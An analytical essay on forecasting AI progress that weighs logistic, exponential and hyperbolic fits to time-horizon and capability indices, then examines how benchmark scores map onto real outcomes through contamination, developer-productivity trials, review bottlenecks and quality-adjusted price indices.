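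The same user proposed a cleverer test. Suppose that the logarithms of a benchmark's task lengths follow a bell curve, as they seemed to on SWE-bench Verified, and that time horizons double at a constant rate. The horizon then moves through the bell curve at constant speed, and scores rise along a symmetrical S-curve. One could fit this S-curve to the first half of the rise and check whether the second half takes longer than the fit predicts, as it would if the models' progress had slowed.

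The signal from one benchmark would be weak. Combining several would reduce the noise but not the effect of faulty tasks, which stretch the upper half on every benchmark that has them. Each benchmark would therefore need a separate audit before the test.

### Successive S-curves

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation for why progress might look exponential and then stop. They treat the time horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that developers later trained it to do:

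h = γ₁ · base(d) · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning(d)).

Both base(d) and reasoning(d) are sigmoid functions of the release date d, and reasoning(d) is zero for a model without reasoning. They are multiplied because reasoning depends on a strong base model and makes that model much more useful. Scaling drove the first phase of growth, and reasoning drove the next once scaling became too expensive.

They prove that a simpler version, a product of k sigmoids (one for each technology) with evenly spaced inflection points, grows exponentially before the first inflection point, grows at a decreasing rate until the last, and then levels off. The growth rate is roughly the number of technologies that haven't yet reached their inflection points. With three technologies whose inflection points are four units of time apart, the rate is about 3 at the start, 2 between the first and second inflection points, 1 between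 the second and third, and 0.1 two units after the last.

In that simpler version, growth can only slow, because every technology is present from the start. Growth can also speed up in the version fitted to the data, because reasoning adds nothing until it appears. Growth then lasts only as long as new technologies keep appearing.

Ge and colleagues' fit dates the inflection point of base models to 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning to 6 June 2026. Neither date is well supported. Nearly every frontier model in the sample after October 2024 is a reasoning model, so from then on the data almost always show the product of the two parts rather than the base alone. The date for reasoning is more than six months after the last model in the sample. The more elaborate model also did not fit better than the simple sigmoid. Its mean squared error was 204, although it had been fitted to the chance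 of success on each task and not to the horizons.

People can at least check the predicted date for reasoning. Five months after that date, Newsroom America reported METR's finding that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is weak evidence against a bend in June, because five months is a short time and the growth rate of a sigmoid falls gradually.

A sequence of techniques need not have a limit, even if each technique does. Suppose that each new technique can multiply the time horizon by at most ten, takes two years to do so, and is then replaced by another. The horizon then grows tenfold every two years, doubling about every seven months, which is METR's original long-run rate. Someone who fitted a logistic curve to the latest technique alone might estimate its limit correctly and still be wrong about how the horizon will grow over the next decade.

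An extrapolation assumes that new techniques will keep arriving as they did during the period its data cover. Modis recalls marketers asking whether his forecasts allowed for a powerful new product from a competitor. He would ask how often competitors had launched one during the years covered by the data. They always answered that it had happened many times, so the trend already included such launches. Similarly, METR's trend includes the arrival of reasoning models, and extending it assumes that more advances of that size will come. Ge and colleagues say nearly the same, and add that nothing guarantees such advances.

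But Modis also says that a big enough change creates a new "species", which needs its own curve. It is a matter of judgement whether reasoning models were a new product or a new species, and the estimated ceiling depends heavily on the answer.

### Lindy's law

In his reply to Ge and colleagues in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts their paper at the top of a list of premature forecasts that a trend would flatten. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting that growth in solar power would too, but the trends continued each time. The list is a good warning against assuming that a curve bends at the moment someone analyses it. But it is weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail, because Alexander chose cases in which they had failed.

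He thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process behind a trend. For a process that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, under which a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. For example, when you walk past a geyser, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely if a sign says the last one was 10 minutes ago, and very unlikely if it says 100,000 years ago.

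Dating the era of scaling from 2019, Alexander expects about seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend lasts less than another two. The calculation assumes a Pareto distribution in which a trend that has lasted T years has a chance of T/(T + s) of lasting at least s more. For T = 7 and s = 2, that is 7/9, or 78%. (With this distribution, seven years is the median. The average is infinite.)

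The result depends on the date from which T is measured. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI dates an acceleration of its capability index to April 2024, roughly two years before the essay. With T = 2, the chance of another change within two years is 50%, more than twice his figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate, from November 2026, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If that was also a change of shape, T is about one year and the chance rises to 67%.

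A change of shape can also be an acceleration, as the last one or two were. Lindy's law doesn't predict the direction of the change, so it can't give the probability of a plateau without an added assumption about how often trends end by flattening.

The law also applies only to people who know nothing else about the process. Alexander says this himself, and he mentions forecasters who model the construction of data centres and expect the current pace of scaling to be sustainable for a few more years. Such models are a much better basis for a forecast than the age of the trend. Alexander demands that anyone predicting a plateau either explain their model or accept something like Lindy's law. This is reasonable, as long as the same demand applies to people who predict that the trend will continue.

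### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A fairer way to compare curves is to test their predictions on data not used to fit them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight curves this way on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks.

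| Curve | Formula or description |
| --- | --- |
| Linear | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for models with and without reasoning |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c·ln t), with c ≥ 0 |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct², with c ≥ 0 |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct), with c > 0 |
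| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

Epoch fitted each curve to the early data and recorded how well it predicted the later data, then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the process. For the capability index, the first round used data up to June 2024. Epoch judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months. It also checked whether their ranking changed when it dropped individual observations.

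Progress had clearly sped up on the first three measures, and fitting a separate line for reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The separate line also benefits from hindsight, since few people fitting curves in June 2024 would have thought to draw one.

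A single straight line fit WeirdML V2 best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained for such conditions. But the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Epoch also warns that the three accelerating measures are mostly about mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and training by trial and error works well, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up.

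None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, and most can't slow down because Epoch restricted their parameters to rule that out. The reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown, but the split showed a faster trend for the newer models. The test is therefore good evidence that a slowdown had not begun on three measures by early 2026, but it isn't evidence about whether a limit exists.

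Adding a logistic curve to the list would probably not have changed this. If the data are still speeding up, the best logistic fit would have a ceiling so far away that its predictions for the next six months would match those of an exponential. Short-range predictions can be used to reject a nearby ceiling, like the one implied by Ge and colleagues, but not to distinguish a distant ceiling from none.

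It is similarly hard to distinguish a faster trend from a single jump, which might be followed by growth at the old pace. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that Claude Mythos was a one-off step. That view no longer fitted once METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who see only public releases may therefore misjudge the shape of the curve even if every measurement is accurate.

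### Curves that become infinite

The last of Epoch's curves, the hyperbola, has a vertical asymptote at the date t₀. The fraction b/(t₀ − t) doubles each time half of the remaining time passes. If t₀ is ten years away and the fraction starts at 1, it reaches 2 after five years, 4 after seven and a half, and 8 after eight and three-quarters.

Milder acceleration can have the same result. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes seven months, the curve becomes infinite in just under six years.

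The date t₀ is as hard to estimate from early data as a ceiling is. In METR's comparison of curves for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the time horizons much better than a hyperbola. Epoch applied its hyperbola to the logarithm of the time horizon, so the horizon itself grows even faster than the hyperbola. Epoch found that several accelerating curves perform well, but this doesn't establish a date at which anything becomes infinite.

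Forecasts of accelerating progress without a limit have also missed. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, includes a trend in which the time horizon doubles faster and faster. In August 2025, a reader commenting on tdo's post noted that this trend put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of the year, whereas GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and took this as strong evidence against the trend. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of a little over one hour for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The accelerating curve was too high by a factor of almost four, at about the same time as the logistic curve was too low by a factor of more than two.

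A measure's definition can also produce a vertical asymptote, just as the definition of a percentage sets a ceiling. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a time horizon relative to humans, who also fail more often on longer tasks. The formula divides by a quantity that shrinks to zero as the rate at which a model's success declines with task length approaches the human rate, so the horizon becomes infinite when the two rates are equal. The post extends a trend in these rates to estimate when this will happen, and calls the trend "quite noisy". A model that matched the human rate would have an infinite horizon on this measure but could still fail most long tasks.

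## From benchmark scores to real-world improvement

An infinite score for a model that fails most long tasks is an extreme case, but every benchmark is an imperfect measure of real-world performance. People who hope or fear that AI is levelling off mostly care about that performance. They can learn about it from a curve of scores only if the relationship between scores and outcomes stays stable.

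### Synthetic benchmarks

Computer engineers had this problem long before language models existed. In the 1970s, one computer might be much faster than another on some tasks and hardly faster on others, and a computing site could run thousands of different programs. Curnow and Wichmann (1976), in *A synthetic benchmark*, wrote one small program to stand in for scientific computing. Statistics from 949 real programs showed how often a computer carried out each kind of basic instruction, such as fetching a number or multiplying. They wrote ten short modules of made-up calculation and adjusted how often each repeated until the mix of instructions roughly matched the real one. The program became known as Whetstone, after the system that had supplied the instruction counts.

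Synthetic benchmarks are vulnerable because nobody needs their output. When Curnow and Wichmann ran a simpler version of their benchmark through optimising compilers (programs that translate code into efficient machine instructions), the compilers skipped large parts of the calculation because the result didn't depend on them. The final version contained much less that they could skip.

Dhrystone was a similar program for everyday computing without fractions. Weicker (1988), in *Dhrystone Benchmark*, attributed its popularity to a need for an easy-to-use test, and that popularity gave companies a reason to do well on it. According to the textbook supplement *Synthetic Benchmarks*, one compiler appeared to include a faster way to copy strings of text that was aimed only at Dhrystone. It raised the Dhrystone score by 20% to 30%, although more than 99% of the string copies in typical programs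 couldn't use it.

A synthetic AI benchmark uses tasks written for scoring rather than taken from real work. FrontierMath is synthetic in this sense. SWE-bench is partly synthetic, because its tasks come from real projects but a program checks the solutions. Few AI benchmarks have a record of what the real work consists of and in what proportions, as Whetstone had with its 949 programs.

### What a stable relation would need

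*Synthetic Benchmarks* ends with an exercise that tests whether a benchmark predicts real performance. Students run Dhrystone and a substantial real program on two computers, with and without optimisation. If Dhrystone predicts real performance, the ratio of the two computers' speeds should be the same on both programs. If it also predicts the value of an optimisation, the optimisation should speed up both programs by the same factor.

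The equivalent for language models is a function F that converts a benchmark score s into an outcome, such as the share of a company's bug reports that a model resolves. For the relation to be stable, F has to be the same for every model and date, and known across the whole range of scores. F doesn't have to be linear. In a simple linear case, half of the solutions that pass a test are good enough to use, so F(s) = s/2, and a score that levels off at 80% means an outcome that levels off at 40%.

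That example is close to a real measurement. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), open-source maintainers reviewed code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 contributions. They would not have merged roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

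On this evidence, an agent that scores 60% would resolve about 30% of issues to a maintainer's satisfaction. METR doesn't call this a fundamental limit on the models, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, and the figure of one half may not hold for later ones. If new models write cleaner code but pass no more tests because the score is already near its error ceiling, the share of mergeable solutions would rise while the score stayed flat. The reverse could also happen if models got better at passing tests but no better at anything maintainers care about.

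### How scores come loose from the work

One reason to expect F to change is that benchmark designers need tasks a program can grade. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) notes that such tasks tend to be self-contained and require little familiarity with a project, and that automatic scoring misses many important abilities. Because training by trial and error also works best on tasks a program can grade, the gap between benchmark scores and performance on other work can widen with each generation of models.

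Leaked test items change the relation in a different way. Suppose that a quarter of a test's questions, with their answers, are in a model's training data, and that the model gets all of those right. If it can solve 40% of the other questions, it scores

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 55%.

A better model that has seen the same leaked questions and can solve 60% of the rest scores 70%. Its ability on new questions is 20 points higher, but its score is only 15 points higher, so contamination flattens the curve as well as raising it. If the share of leaked questions grows over time, the score can rise with no change in ability.

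Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked for signs of contamination across many benchmarks at once. The paper combines 4,605 scores from 782 models into a capability scale, much as the ECI does, and uses ten older benchmarks to link early models to late ones. Zhu then tested whether models with the same overall capability scored equally well on each of these ten benchmarks regardless of release year. They did not on six of the nine benchmarks that the test could cover. Contamination would produce this pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways that could explain it.

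Removing the six benchmarks left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but changed the distances between them. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings does not justify claims about levels or increments. By that reasoning, it does not justify a claim that progress is slowing, because that claim is about increments.

The relation also varies by task. For five benchmarks with records of individual answers, Zhu estimated each model's ability from each benchmark alone and compared these estimates with the general capability scale. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10. A buyer who wanted help with a task as unusual as chess puzzles would learn almost nothing from a general score.

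Training aimed at a test is the closest parallel to the Dhrystone compiler. AI companies certainly have a motive to do it. In Zhu's data, they reported 40% of the scores on the ten linking benchmarks themselves, compared with 19% on the others. But when Epoch compared publicised and unpublicised benchmarks in its original paper, it found an advantage worth less than three months of progress, which could have been chance. Large gains therefore seem unlikely to come from preparing for particular tests. Preparing for everything that a program can grade is harder to detect, because it teaches real skills and scores will also rise on a second benchmark of the same kind.

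### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure an outcome is to give some people the tool, withhold it from others, and compare their work. Laboratory experiments of this kind with programmers mostly found large gains. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, AI assistance made developers 56% faster at writing a very basic web server. That task is unlike most software development, and the model's training data probably contained many similar programs.

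Becker and colleagues, at METR, used real work instead. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, with 1.1 million lines of code on average. Each developer listed issues that needed fixing, and a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each of them. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. When they used AI, it was mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was the percentage change in time,

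S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. Allowing AI made the tasks take 19% longer, but after finishing, the developers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benchmark results did not clearly predict a speedup. The model had a time horizon of about an hour, based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project, and tasks that take an expert two hours may take a newcomer much longer. The horizon therefore gave no reason to expect the model to complete most of these tasks alone. Becker and colleagues also warn that several likely causes of the slowdown were specific to their setting, and that later models might well speed up the same developers.

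METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. By then, agents such as Claude Code and Codex were widely used.

| Trial | Developers | AI tools | Change in time | Confidence interval |
| --- | ---: | --- | ---: | --- |
| February to June 2025 | 16 | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | +19% | +2% to +39% |
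| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | Late-2025 tools | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | Late-2025 tools | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than these estimates, because the developers who expected most from AI were the least willing to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long their tasks took.

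A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context. Its overall estimate of 20% is intentionally on the high side, to explore how much the selection might matter.

This kind of selection can itself put a ceiling on the measured time saving. If developers held back every task on which AI would save more than half of the time, the trial's average measured saving could never exceed 50%, however good the models became. As models improved, developers would hold back more tasks. Results from a series of such trials might therefore level off even as the tools became more useful, and METR expects the selection effects to grow.

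Surveys avoid the selection problem, but respondents may misjudge AI's effect. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Taken literally, these figures imply that respondents expected progress to slow, from a 54% rise in the first year to a 25% rise in the second. But the developers in the first trial had misjudged even the direction of the effect. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller changes in value than any other subgroup.

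Outside software, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory, using models from mid-2025, when models already did well on written biology tests. Of the novices who could use the models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

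### Checking and review

A rising success rate can leave productivity unchanged at first and raise it a great deal later. For example, suppose a task takes a developer 120 minutes by hand. Instructing a model and checking its answer takes 45 minutes, and if the answer is wrong, the developer then does the task by hand. With a success rate of p, the average time with the model is 45 + 120(1 − p) minutes.

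| Success rate | Average time | Change from 120 minutes |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| 25% | 135 minutes | +12.5% |
| 50% | 105 minutes | −12.5% |
| 75% | 75 minutes | −37.5% |
| 95% | 51 minutes | −57.5% |
| 99%, no checking | 5 minutes | −96% |

Using the model wastes time when it succeeds on fewer than 37.5% of tasks, and a developer who knew this would not use it below that rate. Developers in the first METR trial were also free not to use AI, so it probably would not have slowed them down unless they overestimated how useful it was.

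The last row assumes that at 99% the developer trusts the model enough to stop checking and only has to write the instructions. Four more points then make the work ten times as fast, while the previous 20 points less than doubled its speed. The score at which the developer can stop checking depends on how much harm an undetected mistake would do. A benchmark curve that is flattening near 100% could therefore be about to reach that score and produce the largest gain in speed, or it could level off just below it and miss that gain.

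Even a model that never failed would run into the parts of a job it doesn't do. If writing code takes up a share w of the time, and a model makes the writing k times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − w) + w/k)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table assumes that writing takes 70% of the time and that review, which takes the other 30%, doesn't speed up.

| Speed of writing | Speed of the whole job |
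| ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 3.26 |

The right-hand column has a horizontal asymptote at 3.33. This limit comes entirely from the 30% that the models don't speed up, so it would remain even if they improved forever. If AI-written code also took reviewers 20% longer, the limit would fall to 2.78.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) documents such a bottleneck at a company with a "2x mandate" for its developers. AI-authored pull requests grew to about 90% of the total. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to review. AI-authored requests were about 56% larger and just as likely to be merged, but took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar result from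 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

The company moved past its limit by changing how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Later the company began to approve some changes automatically. In terms of Amdahl's law, it moved part of the review from the 30% of the work that models don't speed up to the part that they do. This kind of asymptote holds only while people organise the work in the same way. However, the equal merge rate doesn't establish that quality held up, because the standard for merging changed along with the amount of human review.

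Counts of code can also exaggerate the benefit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. According to Becker and colleagues, activity can grow without more work getting done because AI code may be wordier and developers may split one change into several. The measured effect of AI on software development therefore depends on whether one counts activity or releases, even though both are outcomes in real work.

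### Benchmarks built from paid work

Researchers can also build benchmarks from paid work instead of converting scores into outcomes. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues, uses complete freelance projects and measures how many a model finishes to a standard a client would accept.

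GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2025. On GDPval, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half the comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Newer models have raised both scores, but the contrast shows that taking tasks from paid work doesn't produce a single measure of economic usefulness. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, while a freelance project can take days and fails if any important part of it is bad.

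Trends on these benchmarks are also hard to compare with trends in general capability because few models have been tested on both. Zhu found GDPval scores for 11 of the 782 models in the dataset and Remote Labor Index scores for 12. That is too few to establish whether scores on paid work follow the same curve as scores on other tests.

Both are percentages, so both will level off, but it is clearer what their ceilings mean than on most tests. A model that scored 100% on the Remote Labor Index could do every project in the set well enough to be paid for it, so a plateau at that level would come after the economic change people wanted to know about.

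The forecasting group AI Futures observed that AI revenue grows about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, which is more direct evidence that capability scores and economic results move together. If this relationship were stable, revenue would flatten when the ECI did.

But any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will appear to be linked in this way. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, the observed link amounts to revenue growing about 8.6-fold a year while capability rose. A marketing budget that grew steadily over the same period would fit just as well. A better test would be whether revenue growth changed when the ECI's slope did.

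The relation can't continue for long in any case. Three tenfold increases would take yearly revenue from $100 billion to $100 trillion, which is close to the output of the world economy. At the recent pace, the index would rise the necessary 45 ECI points in a little over three years. By then, either the index would have to be rising more slowly or revenue would have to be growing less per point, and the second is more likely.

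### Revenue, adoption and prices

Plotting revenue instead of benchmark scores gives the vertical axis a familiar unit with a true zero and measures something customers pay for, but revenue can change for reasons other than model improvement. Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and it can rise because a company hired more salespeople or level off because a competitor cut its prices. If prices fall by 40% in a year, customers have to buy 67% more just to keep revenue the same, so revenue could be flat in a year when models improved and people used them much more.

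Adoption rates, like exam scores, cannot exceed 100%. At the company where management mandated AI use, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests, so that share could rise by at most ten percentage points, even if the models became ten times as useful. Adoption figures also depend heavily on what is counted. In February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of commits (saved changes to code) on the hosting site GitHub at about 4%. A company that tries AI once may count the same as one that depends on it, and a mandate can raise adoption without any improvement in the models.

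Prices look more promising, because one can ask what a fixed level of capability costs. A matched-model index follows the posted price of each existing model, and Zhu found that it fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Companies seldom change the price of a model already on sale. They release a better one at a similar price, and the old index misses the improvement. Zhu therefore fitted a hedonic index, which adjusts for quality:

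log p = α + βθ + δₜ

Here p is a model's price per token, θ is its capability, β is how much more one pays for extra capability, and δₜ is the price level in month t with capability held constant. On this index, prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly, so the entire decline in the index came from the greater capability of the models on sale.

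Because θ comes from benchmark scores, the index has the same problems they do. Removing the six suspect benchmarks reduced the yearly fall from 59% to 32% or from 40% to 29%, depending on how Zhu handled the uncertainty in θ. The second reduction could be due to chance. The axis in dollars therefore still depends on benchmarks, and it requires an interval scale of capability.

The decline also came in steps. Half of it came in February and September 2025, mainly because of new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall. On a chart of only those seven months, the price of capability would appear to have reached its floor, though the ECI frontier was still rising.

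A price can't fall below zero dollars, whatever happens to the technology. If it falls by 40% every year, it approaches an asymptote at zero, while its logarithm falls in a straight line forever.

Buyers mostly care about the price per finished task, not per token. These prices can move in opposite directions because a reasoning model may use many more tokens per answer. Zhu calculated the yearly change in the quality-adjusted price per task in three ways, each covering a different period.

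| Period | Method | Yearly change in log price | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | ---: | --- |
| April 2025 to July 2026 | One regression for all months | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | Rolling 7-month windows | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| March to July 2026 | Rolling 13-month windows | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The price rises in two of the series and falls in the third, and every interval includes zero, so the data don't establish a trend in either direction. The main reason is that the number of tokens each model uses per task comes from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

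Emberson and Roodman, whose work Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, if one always uses the cheapest model and setting. Zhu's per-task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier, too few to confirm or contradict the estimate.
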